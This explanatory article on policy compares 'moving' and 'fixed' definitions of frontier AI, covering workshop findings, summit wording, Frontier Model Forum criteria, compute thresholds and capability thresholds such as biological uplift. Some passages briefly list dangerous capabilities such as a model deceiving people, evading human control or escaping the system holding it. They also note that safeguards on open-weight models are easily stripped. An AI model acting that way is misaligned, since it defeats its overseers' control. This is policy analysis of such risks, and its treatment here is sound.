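# Moving and fixed definitions of "frontier AI"

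## What "frontier AI" means and how two definitions arose

"Frontier AI" is a term for the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments, companies and researchers began using it widely in 2023, mainly in writing about severe risks to the public. It has since appeared in laws and bills that give developers extra duties if their models count as frontier.

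The term "frontier AI" has two meanings. Under a moving definition, it means the most capable models at the time, so a model can leave the category when better ones come out. Under a fixed definition, it means any model at or above a set level of dangerous capability. For some time both definitions covered nearly the same few systems, so people could use the term without saying which they meant. That has become harder as other developers, many of whom publish their models for anyone to download, reach levels that the leading companies passed months earlier.

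### Basic terms

Almost every model that people call frontier is a foundation model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of a foundation model, which is a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The most common kind is the large language model, which first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and in doing so learns many other skills, such as translation and programming. Narrow AI, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, does only one task or a few.

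Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, normally means operations per second and measures a computer's speed, but some policy writing mixes the two up.) A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, would have used more compute than that of any model then in existence, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). More compute generally brings more capability, as the UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* explains. Lawmakers therefore often use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, in place of a direct measure of ability.

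Training produces a file of weights, the numerical settings that determine how the model responds. A company with a closed model keeps this file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can no longer enforce safety controls. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra reports that her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to strip the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested.

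A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For instance, an evaluator might give the model software with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed such tests for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm to the public. Helping a non-expert make a biological weapon would be one. Their list includes cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and escaping the computer system that holds the model. They also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. A model that refuses every harmful request may still have a dangerous capability, and if its weights are open, a user can remove the refusals.

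The UK government noted that users often discover abilities that testing before release missed, and better prompts or added tools such as web browsers can improve a model's performance without changing its weights.

### The distinction that Toner and Fist drew

The clearest early statement of the two meanings came from a series of workshops in the summer of 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held them jointly. The participants included supporters and sceptics of frontier AI regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. One of the workshops' two questions was how regulation should define "frontier AI".

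Helen Toner and Timothy Fist concluded that "frontier AI" was hard to define satisfactorily, partly because people meant different things by it. Some meant models at or beyond the current cutting edge, while others meant any model above a certain level of risk.

They thought the cutting-edge sense was more intuitive, since a frontier in ordinary speech is where known territory stops. They also saw that this sense leaves open how much to include. A "thin" frontier would include only models of unprecedented ability or scale, while a "thicker" one would still move forward over time but include some models slightly behind the leaders. The riskiness sense fits ordinary speech badly because it would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, but it matches the reason for regulating, which is the possibility of severe harm.

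Toner and Fist nevertheless judged the moving definition the more feasible basis for regulation, because of what they wanted regulation to do at that point. Nobody knew how general-purpose models would develop, so they proposed to start by giving the US government a better view of the newest ones, perhaps through a registry in which developers would report training compute, test results and security practices. A rule with that purpose has to cover whichever models are newest. They were much more hesitant about mandatory safety measures, and pointed out that there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Regulators would have needed such tests to apply a fixed definition. Toner and Fist's preference is therefore a good argument for a moving definition in a 2023 reporting law, but a weaker one for a law that restricts what people may do with a dangerous model.

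They left open how to treat narrow models. An advanced descendant of AlphaFold might pose serious risks, but it would be very different from the large general-purpose systems that people associate with the word "frontier".

### How the term spread

The moving sense is the older of the two. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, traced the phrase through dictionaries and news archives. The adjective "frontier", meaning at the leading edge of research or technology, goes back at least to a 1955 article on guided missiles. "Frontier AI" itself appeared in news reports around 2018, quite a few of them Chinese. In March 2018, China Daily reported a minister's plans to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In these reports, the phrase meant new research and had no particular association with danger.

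Two 2023 papers introduced danger into the discussion of frontier AI, but they defined the term differently. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, loosely described the frontier by comparison with the most capable existing models. In July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Seven people, including Anderljung, co-wrote both papers. Fist, another co-author of the July paper, preferred the comparative definition a few months later, though the July paper says that its authors need not agree with all of it.

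Companies and governments then used whichever definition suited them. Later in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and described frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. This is a thin frontier in Toner and Fist's terms. The British government used both definitions within a few months. Nerlich recounts that it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, explaining "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. For its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, it used a moving definition based on comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

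The summit papers use both ideas. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) bases the summit's scope on the risks of AI systems, but defines frontier AI by rank among existing models. A diagram in the longer discussion paper places narrow AI with dangerous capabilities inside the scope and "sub-frontier foundation models" outside it. The summit therefore selected narrow models by their danger and general-purpose models by how they compared with their competitors.

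The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the moving wording. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Signatories that had not yet published frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models were to do so. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

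Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) calls for rejecting it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) connects it with the American West, where people used talk of a frontier to excuse conquest and exploitation.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition and lists three versions: one relative, one based on risk and one based on training compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a moving definition. It declines to set a threshold for training compute and lets the boundary shift with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

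### Why the difference hardly mattered in 2023, and why it does now

When the two definitions appeared, no model had been confirmed to meet the fixed one. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as dangerous as those they had in mind. They were concerned with the next generation, and because nobody could predict which model would be the first to have such capabilities, they suggested watching those that advanced the state of the art. Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier by rank because, they wrote, extreme risks would "in the near-term" be concentrated there. Each group was in effect using the other's definition as a rough guide to its own. This worked because the leading models were also the most likely to become dangerous first, and because only a few companies could afford to build them. Even Schuett, a co-author of the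 July paper, listed the definitions from both papers as "similar" to the Seoul wording.

At that time, it also did little harm if a model dropped out of the category. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post that noticed the two meanings early, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then at the cutting edge but would presumably stop being frontier once a much more powerful GPT-5 appeared. If GPT-4 had no dangerous capability to begin with, it matters little that a frontier rule stops applying to it.

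Now suppose a company finishes a model in 2026 that outperforms all others, and tests show that it can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. It is a frontier model under either definition. By 2028 the model is unchanged, but twenty newer models outperform it. It is no longer a frontier model under a moving definition, so any duties attached to that status may have lapsed. It remains one under a fixed definition because it can still guide a non-expert through making the weapon, although other models can now do the same and defences may have improved.

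Suppose that in 2028 a second developer publishes the weights of a new model that exactly matches the 2026 one. Because the weights are public, no one can withdraw the new model, unlike the 2026 one. It was frontier from the start under a fixed definition, but may never have been frontier under a moving one, even on the day of its release.

Even under a fixed definition, a model's classification can change after release. If someone finds a better way to prompt an old model or connects it to better tools, the same weights may reach a capability threshold that they seemed to miss at first.

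In October 2023, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* already expected open-source models to keep improving behind the frontier. In 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reported that an open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. About five months earlier, Anthropic had limited the release of one of its own models because it had that ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

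The choice of meaning directly affects what a law covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, points out that courts in many countries read a statutory term in its ordinary sense, which may differ from the specialist one. It also warns that laws go wrong when they regulate a proxy for the real concern and the proxy stops tracking it. US export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a set speed, which covered too many machines as computers got faster, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. A law that uses the word "frontier" can instead end up covering too few models. If legislators choose the word because they fear dangerous models, and a court gives it the everyday sense, which Toner and Fist took to be the moving one, the statute will gradually stop covering models that are still as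 capable of harm as they were when it passed.

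## Defining the frontier by the most capable models of the day

A court that read "frontier" in its everyday sense would still have to decide how close to the best a model must be to qualify. Governments, companies and researchers have given at least four answers. Some of these usually cover nearly the same models, but they cover different ones when progress stops, when one laboratory pulls far ahead, or when the public cannot use the strongest models.

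### Four wordings

The best-known wording is the one the UK government used for the Bletchley summit, which defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of "today's most advanced models". The UK government's text of the Seoul commitments omits "today's" and covers AI systems as well as models.

The word "today's" could mean the day on which someone applies the definition, or the day in 2023 on which the government published it. The second reading would set a fixed level of general ability, so any model as good as GPT-4 would count as frontier forever. The government evidently meant the first, because it was also working out where the frontier stood and where it might move next. The word "systems" includes the software and tools around a model, so an overtaken model could return to the frontier if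 someone connected it to much better tools.

The Frontier Model Forum's original wording was stricter, requiring a model to exceed the most advanced existing models. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum*, only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join. Taken literally, the wording hardly works, because any such model would itself be one of the most advanced existing models and could not exceed itself. The four founding companies also could not easily have all met the test at the same time.

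The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* currently defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on a range of conventional benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum applies this definition to membership, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. In Toner and Fist's terms, the Forum replaced a thin frontier with a thicker one, for reasons that had more to do with who could usefully join than with which models were dangerous.

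Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information inspect leading AI companies. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a wide range of tests of general ability. They chose capabilities over computing power or research spending because capabilities are more directly connected to risk. Their proposal is mainly about closed models, since open-weight models raise different problems for auditors.

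Shevlane and colleagues give what they call a loose definition, with two conditions. A frontier model must come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models. It must also differ from other models in scale, design (such as a new architecture) or the resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours. Unlike the other wordings, this second condition excludes a close copy of a familiar model, however capable.

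Anyone who writes a moving definition has to make three choices. The first is the reference set, which is the group of models with which a regulator compares a new one. The second is the measure that determines which of two models is better. The third is the width of the band, which is how far behind the best model another can be and still count as frontier.

| Definition | Reference set | Measure | Width of the band |
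|---|---|---|---|
| UK government (Bletchley and Seoul) | The most advanced models | Capabilities across a wide variety of tasks, with no tests named | None: a model must at least match them |
| Frontier Model Forum | All other models in wide deployment for 12 months or more | A range of conventional benchmarks or high-risk assessments | Anything better than the best of those older models |
| Brundage and colleagues | The state of the art | A broad suite of general benchmarks | One year |
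| Shevlane and colleagues | The most capable existing models | Average capabilities | "Close to" the average, and also different from other models |

Toner and Fist's distinction between thin and thick concerns only the last column, but it has large practical effects. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Barry estimated, and by about as much in other areas, the best of them fall outside a thin frontier but well inside a one-year band. Schuett suggests a training-compute threshold as one way to apply the Seoul wording, but a fixed number of operations does not move with the leading models unless someone keeps updating it.

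### Unreleased models

Laboratories have stronger models in-house than they sell. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might use certain dangerous systems only internally, or give only certain customers access to versions with fewer safeguards. It is unclear whether these models should count in defining the frontier.

Suppose a laboratory has an internal model that scores 100 on some broad test, while the best model on the market scores 80. If the reference set includes the internal model, the "match or exceed" wording sets the bar at 100, and no model on the market is frontier, not even those that millions of people use. Other developers could not tell whether their own models qualified, because they would not know the score to match. If the reference set includes only released models, the bar is 80, and both models are frontier.

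It is therefore better to let an unreleased model count as frontier but keep it out of the reference set. The Forum's wording has this effect because it requires the older models to be on the market, but not the new model that has to beat them.

The other definitions leave open whether unreleased models count towards the state of the art. Shevlane and colleagues refer to "existing" models, which literally includes secret ones. The one-year rule depends on whether a regulator counts internal models. If it does, and they are four months ahead of public ones, a public model must be within eight months of the best public model to qualify. The Seoul commitments clearly apply to unreleased models, because companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, but they do not make clear whether a company should compare its model with its rivals' unreleased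 ones.

The Forum's solution depends on what counts as "widely deployed". If a developer offers its best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a model that could build cyberattack tools, the 12-month period might never begin. The model would then never raise the threshold for other developers' models. It is also unclear whether a model remains in the reference set after its developer withdraws it.

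### Models that lead in one field

Suppose a model scores 95 in biology, 40 in programming and 45 in mathematics, while the best all-round model scores 80, 90 and 85. The first model is the best in the world at biology, but its simple average is 60, against 85 for the second. If programming and mathematics split the remaining weight equally, biology would need three quarters of the total weight for the two models to tie.

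The idea of a frontier does not determine what the weights should be. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "average capabilities" involves many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. The "match or exceed" wording is vaguer still. If a model has to match every capability of the most advanced models, then neither of two leading models qualifies when each is better than the other at something. If it has to match only one, a mediocre general model with a single outstanding skill qualifies.

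The Forum's definition is broader because a model can meet it through either kind of test. A general-purpose model that is unimpressive on conventional benchmarks can still qualify by doing well on a range of high-risk assessments.

The one-year rule excludes the biology model. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and note that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. They suggest that a regulator could set one threshold for general ability and others for particular kinds of risk, with a model needing to meet only one to qualify. This would help, but somebody would have to decide which risks deserve a threshold, and avoiding that decision is one attraction of a moving definition.

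Even the British government did not keep to one position. Its discussion paper left out powerful narrow systems, including the image generator DALL·E 3. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the government published a few days later, added specific narrow AI that could cause harm and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The summit's introduction explains that narrow AI was hard to leave out because nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general AI that uses narrow AI as a tool.

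### If progress stops

Brundage and colleagues describe their definition as similar to the Forum's, the main difference being that theirs includes systems. This is accurate as long as the best models keep improving. Suppose the best models score 50 in January 2026, 60 in July 2026 and 70 in January 2027, and each is widely deployed immediately. In January 2027, a model needs a score above 50 to be frontier under the Forum's rule, and at least 50 under their one-year rule.

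Now suppose that no model ever beats 70. Little changes for the next year. After January 2028, the model that scored 70 has been widely deployed for more than 12 months, so under the Forum's rule any other model has to beat it to count as frontier. None does, which leaves the record holder as the only frontier model. It still qualifies because it has to outperform only *other* models.

If a rival deploys a second model with a score of 70 in 2029, that model does not qualify, because it only equals the record. A year later it joins the reference set, and the original record holder stops qualifying because it no longer outperforms every other model there. No model is then at the frontier, although the two best models in the world are as capable as before.

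Under the one-year rule, by contrast, a model has to score 70 after January 2028, because the leaders passed every lower score more than a year earlier. A model with 69 drops out. The rival's 2029 model counts because it equals the record, and so does every later model that reaches 70. The category therefore shrinks at first and then grows again as other developers catch up. It is never empty, because the model with the highest score always qualifies.

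In an appendix on definitions, Brundage and colleagues write that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave "very few systems being in scope, and vice versa". A model 10 points behind the leaders is half a year behind if they gain 20 points a year, but two years behind, and no longer frontier, if they gain only 5. When progress speeds up, a year covers a wider range of scores, so more systems fit within it. This assumes that followers trail by a steady number of points. If they trail by a steady number of months, the speed of progress makes no difference. The appendix is therefore right about the early part of a stall, but under its own rule the number of frontier systems would rise again if rivals matched the top score.

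If progress stalled for long, the "match or exceed" wording would gradually cover every developer that caught up, perhaps most of the industry. Shevlane and colleagues' second condition would keep the group smaller, because a new model with a familiar design, scale and mix of abilities would not be different enough to count.

Benchmark scores can also stop rising while models are still becoming more capable. Once the leading models answer every question in a test correctly, no later model can outperform them on it. If this happened across the chosen benchmarks, the Forum's category would start to empty. Whoever maintains such a rule has to keep replacing the tests with harder ones.

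### If one laboratory leaps ahead

Suppose instead that in January 2027 one laboratory deploys a model that scores 100, while its best rivals' models score 60. The "match or exceed" wording removes the rivals from the frontier that day, even though their models have the same abilities and users as the day before.

Under the Forum's rule, rival models remain frontier until a more capable new model has been in wide deployment for 12 months. Then they all lose that status at once, except any that have beaten the new model. One company's decision about what to release can therefore determine whether other companies' models count as frontier. If the leading laboratory keeps its new model for internal use, the 12 months never start and its rivals' models remain frontier.

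The one-year rule is ambiguous about what "a year behind" means. It could mean the time since 60 was the best score in the world, in which case the rivals have until January 2028. It could also mean the time the rivals would need to catch up. If leaders normally gain 20 points a year, the rivals are already two years behind when the new model appears, so they drop out immediately. The two readings agree when progress is steady, which may be why the wording does not distinguish them, but a law would have to specify which one applies.

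Even when one laboratory is far ahead, the others may be doing something risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part in audits, responsible developers bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest links. They are writing about voluntary participation, but a definition that exempted every company except the leader could have the same effect.

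Sudden changes of rank also make planning difficult. A developer that starts training a model cannot know whether the finished model will count as frontier, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues concede that cruder measures, such as computing power, revenue or spending, are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

### The case for a moving definition

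The strongest reason to single out the newest and most capable models is that researchers understand them least. Shevlane and colleagues consider these models uniquely risky because they can do more things well, which opens more ways to cause harm, and because researchers have had less time to understand them. Greater capability matters because large-scale harm is normally hard to cause. Even well-resourced terrorist groups that try to cause it often fail, so extra help could make a difference.

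American law already regulates some things because they are unfamiliar. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on the list is legally new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. A definition of "frontier" could work the same way, with models leaving the category once regulators understood their abilities and risks well enough.

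This comparison also shows that rank is only a rough guide if the purpose is to watch models that nobody yet understands. A model that a competitor overtakes a week after release would drop out of a narrowly defined frontier before anyone had studied it. If progress stalled, the most capable model would still count as frontier after years of study. The Forum's 12 months fit the purpose better than rank alone, because outsiders have had time to examine a model that has been in wide use for a year. A definition based directly on familiarity would fit better still, but it would be harder to apply. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, officials would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or the power to classify models case by case.

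A moving definition can also keep the regulated group small. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that the category should stay limited to the relatively few models that warrant exceptional rules. If it grows too wide, developers of fairly harmless models have to pay for risk plans, audits and reports, and the rules lose their focus. Maldonado mainly criticizes the fixed compute threshold, which would cover more than 200 models by 2030, according to one projection.

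The size of the group depends on the width of the band. A thin band may contain two or three models, while a one-year band could include nearly every serious developer if they all follow closely behind the leaders. Maldonado also wants the definition to rest on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, which can conflict with keeping the group small. If 50 models acquire such a capability, a regulator must either cover all of them or cover only the top few and leave out others that have the same capability.

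Finally, a moving definition needs no agreed list of dangers, because general benchmarks can identify the leading models even when nobody has foreseen the risks they pose. The benchmarks must be good, though, and the Institute for Law & AI's paper notes that the varied abilities of general-purpose models are difficult to measure accurately. Examining the leading models early may have another benefit, since Brundage and colleagues expect that what auditors learn from the most advanced systems can inform tests and safeguards for weaker models that later pose similar risks.

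### Rank and danger

The main objection is that a model's rank does not indicate how dangerous it is. The most capable model counts as frontier even if it has no dangerous capabilities, and a model with dangerous capabilities stops counting as frontier once enough others overtake it.

When the UK government chose the scope of the Bletchley summit, it assumed that more capable models are more dangerous. In 2023 this was a reasonable guide to where new dangers would appear first. Whether a dangerous model should be exempt from special rules once other models surpass it is a separate question.

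Defenders of a moving definition can reply that no threshold is perfect, a point Brundage and colleagues make about audits. A threshold can be so broad that companies face audits out of proportion to their real risk, or so narrow that dangerous systems receive too little scrutiny. People differ about which error they would rather tolerate. One remedy Brundage and colleagues mention is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. That would help the developer of a top-ranked but harmless model, but it would not address a dangerous model that has fallen out of the band, because exemptions only remove models from the category. To bring that model back, a regulator would need the power to add models based on their capabilities, whatever their rank.

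## Defining the frontier by a fixed level of dangerous capability

A fixed definition depends on what a model can do, so a dangerous model stays in the category even after others overtake it. The best-known version comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who define frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities", meaning capabilities that put public safety and global security at severe risk. They concede that this is not precise enough for a regulation, but its wording already shows most of the difficulties with a fixed definition.

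### The wording of the 2023 definition

The definition covers only foundation models, so it excludes a program built solely to search for toxic molecules, however effective that program is. It includes a general model if someone could fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) until it posed a severe risk in a single field.

"Highly capable" is the vaguest part of the definition. A footnote in the paper describes frontier systems as having "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities, which sounds like a moving definition. But the paper also predicts that once researchers have identified some dangerous systems, regulators will be able to identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even if the resulting models are behind the state of the art. This suggests that the definition covers those models too.

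Anderljung and colleagues define severe risk as significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. Their examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. They admit that they do not know where to draw the line, and suggest a scale like the one in the UK's National Risk Register. The register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

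"Could" is the most important word in the definition because many of the rules that Anderljung and colleagues propose, such as a risk assessment before release, have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. If the definition covered only models that *do* have dangerous capabilities, the duty to test would apply only to models that tests had already shown to be dangerous, and a developer could avoid that duty by never testing.

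Almost any model could conceivably turn out to be dangerous, so the paper's appendix calls for "good reason to believe" that a model might be dangerous, and for clear exemptions where there is no reasonable probability of danger. A model can also leave the category as people learn more about it. The paper suggests that a model could receive the label "no severe risk" after perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk.

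A rule that covers models that could have a dangerous capability takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two levels of cyberattack capability. It had not yet classified the model, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

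### Capability, risk and expected harm

Anderljung and colleagues also call frontier AI "a dynamic category". A model that qualifies at first may later stop qualifying because society has built better defences or researchers understand the risks better. As under a moving definition, a model can leave the category without changing, but here it leaves because it is considered less dangerous rather than because other models have surpassed it.

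Strictly speaking, then, their definition fixes something closer to a level of risk, not a capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. They treat a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A regulator could also fix a level of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its likelihood.

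Suppose a model can turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack within one day. Companies take 30 days to install the repair, which leaves attackers 29 days. If each of those days carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that costs $100 million, the chance of an attack is about 2.9% per flaw and the expected harm is about $2.9 million. If companies then learn to install repairs within two days, attackers have only one day, so the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected harm to $100,000. The model is as capable as before, so it still meets any capability threshold it met earlier, but a rule that allowed a risk of up to 1% per flaw would no longer restrict it.

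Risk can also rise while a model stays the same. Suppose a model correctly explains every stage of making a biological weapon, but one stage takes a practical laboratory skill that few people have, and only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past it. If somebody tries once every ten years on average, and success would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is one death a year. If laboratories then begin to sell that stage as a service without checking who their customers are, and 1 attempt in 20 succeeds, the expected harm rises to 50 deaths a year. A regulator that had cleared the model under a limit of ten expected deaths a year would have to reconsider its decision.

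In the second case, whether the capability has changed depends on how it is defined. The model's ability to explain every stage correctly is the same as before, but the model can now enable a non-expert to make a weapon, without any change to its weights, because the non-expert can buy the part that was missing. Most developers word their biological thresholds in terms of what a model enables a non-expert to do, which makes the thresholds less fixed than they look.

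Risk and expected harm usually rise and fall together, but not always. A model that adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack killing 100 people adds one expected death a year. So does a model that adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack killing a million people. A limit on expected harm treats the two models alike, while a limit on risk can be stricter about the larger disaster. Koessler and colleagues found that, at least for deaths, regulators in other industries more often set limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value. The yearly likelihood those regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

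In principle a regulator should care about risk, since a capability that nobody can use to do harm needs no special rules. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

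Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces how a model could lead to harm, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for decisions. The threshold is easier to apply than a risk estimate, but it depends on assumptions, such as how fast companies repair software, and somebody has to recalculate it when those conditions change. Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

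### How developers use capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them a compromise because they are more closely connected to risk than training compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

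According to the Forum's report on risk taxonomy, developers typically apply two thresholds. They first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released the model without extra safeguards. If it does, they ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough for them to release the model or train it further. Only the first step resembles a fixed definition of the frontier. A model with effective safeguards still has the dangerous capability and should stay in the category, because otherwise its developer might have no duty to keep the safeguards.

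Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and looks for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to follow them. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some significant but less than severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's models had begun to approach or cross thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

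Anthropic's thresholds still identify dangerous models, but reaching one no longer commits the company to everything it thinks the danger calls for. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

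These companies do not use their thresholds to define the word "frontier". Even Koessler and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper with the fixed definition, adopt the moving definition from the Seoul summit and then discuss thresholds for models within that group. Google DeepMind likewise tests each new frontier model against its critical levels before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It may run a lighter check on models that are not at the frontier. This approach is sensible for a leading company, whose newest models are normally the first to reach a threshold. It suits a regulator less well, because a regulator must also deal with developers whose models reach the same threshold later.

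### A biological threshold in detail

Developers agree most closely about help for non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the Forum's member companies use slight variations on one threshold in their frameworks. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Specialists call this extra help "uplift". The brief gives the companies' wordings as of May 2025, some of which also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

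| Developer | Who receives the help | What they become able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event | Not stated |
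| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

The last column determines whether the threshold is really fixed. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the resources of 2023, and 30% could with a new model. The model's uplift is 25 percentage points. A few years later, other public models allow 28% of novices to succeed, and a company releases another model with which 30% succeed. This model's uplift is still 25 points measured against 2023 resources, but only 2 points measured against what is available when it is released, and with that later baseline it would probably not reach the threshold.

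A capability threshold measured against current resources is therefore something like a moving definition. In its brief, the Forum recognises that a fixed baseline year prevents this "shifting goalpost", but warns that it may become too inflexible as other risks and resources change. Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses a 2023 baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

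To test for uplift, evaluators can give one group of non-experts access to the model and another group only the baseline resources, then compare their results. The Forum's brief recommends these studies to find out whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Biosafety specialists can also probe the model for dangerous ideas, and sets of questions or laboratory tasks can measure its knowledge and its ability to do biological research on its own. Evaluators look at separate obstacles to making and using a weapon, including planning, acquiring materials and equipment, design and release. The brief advises developers to weigh all this evidence together because a single test is rarely conclusive.

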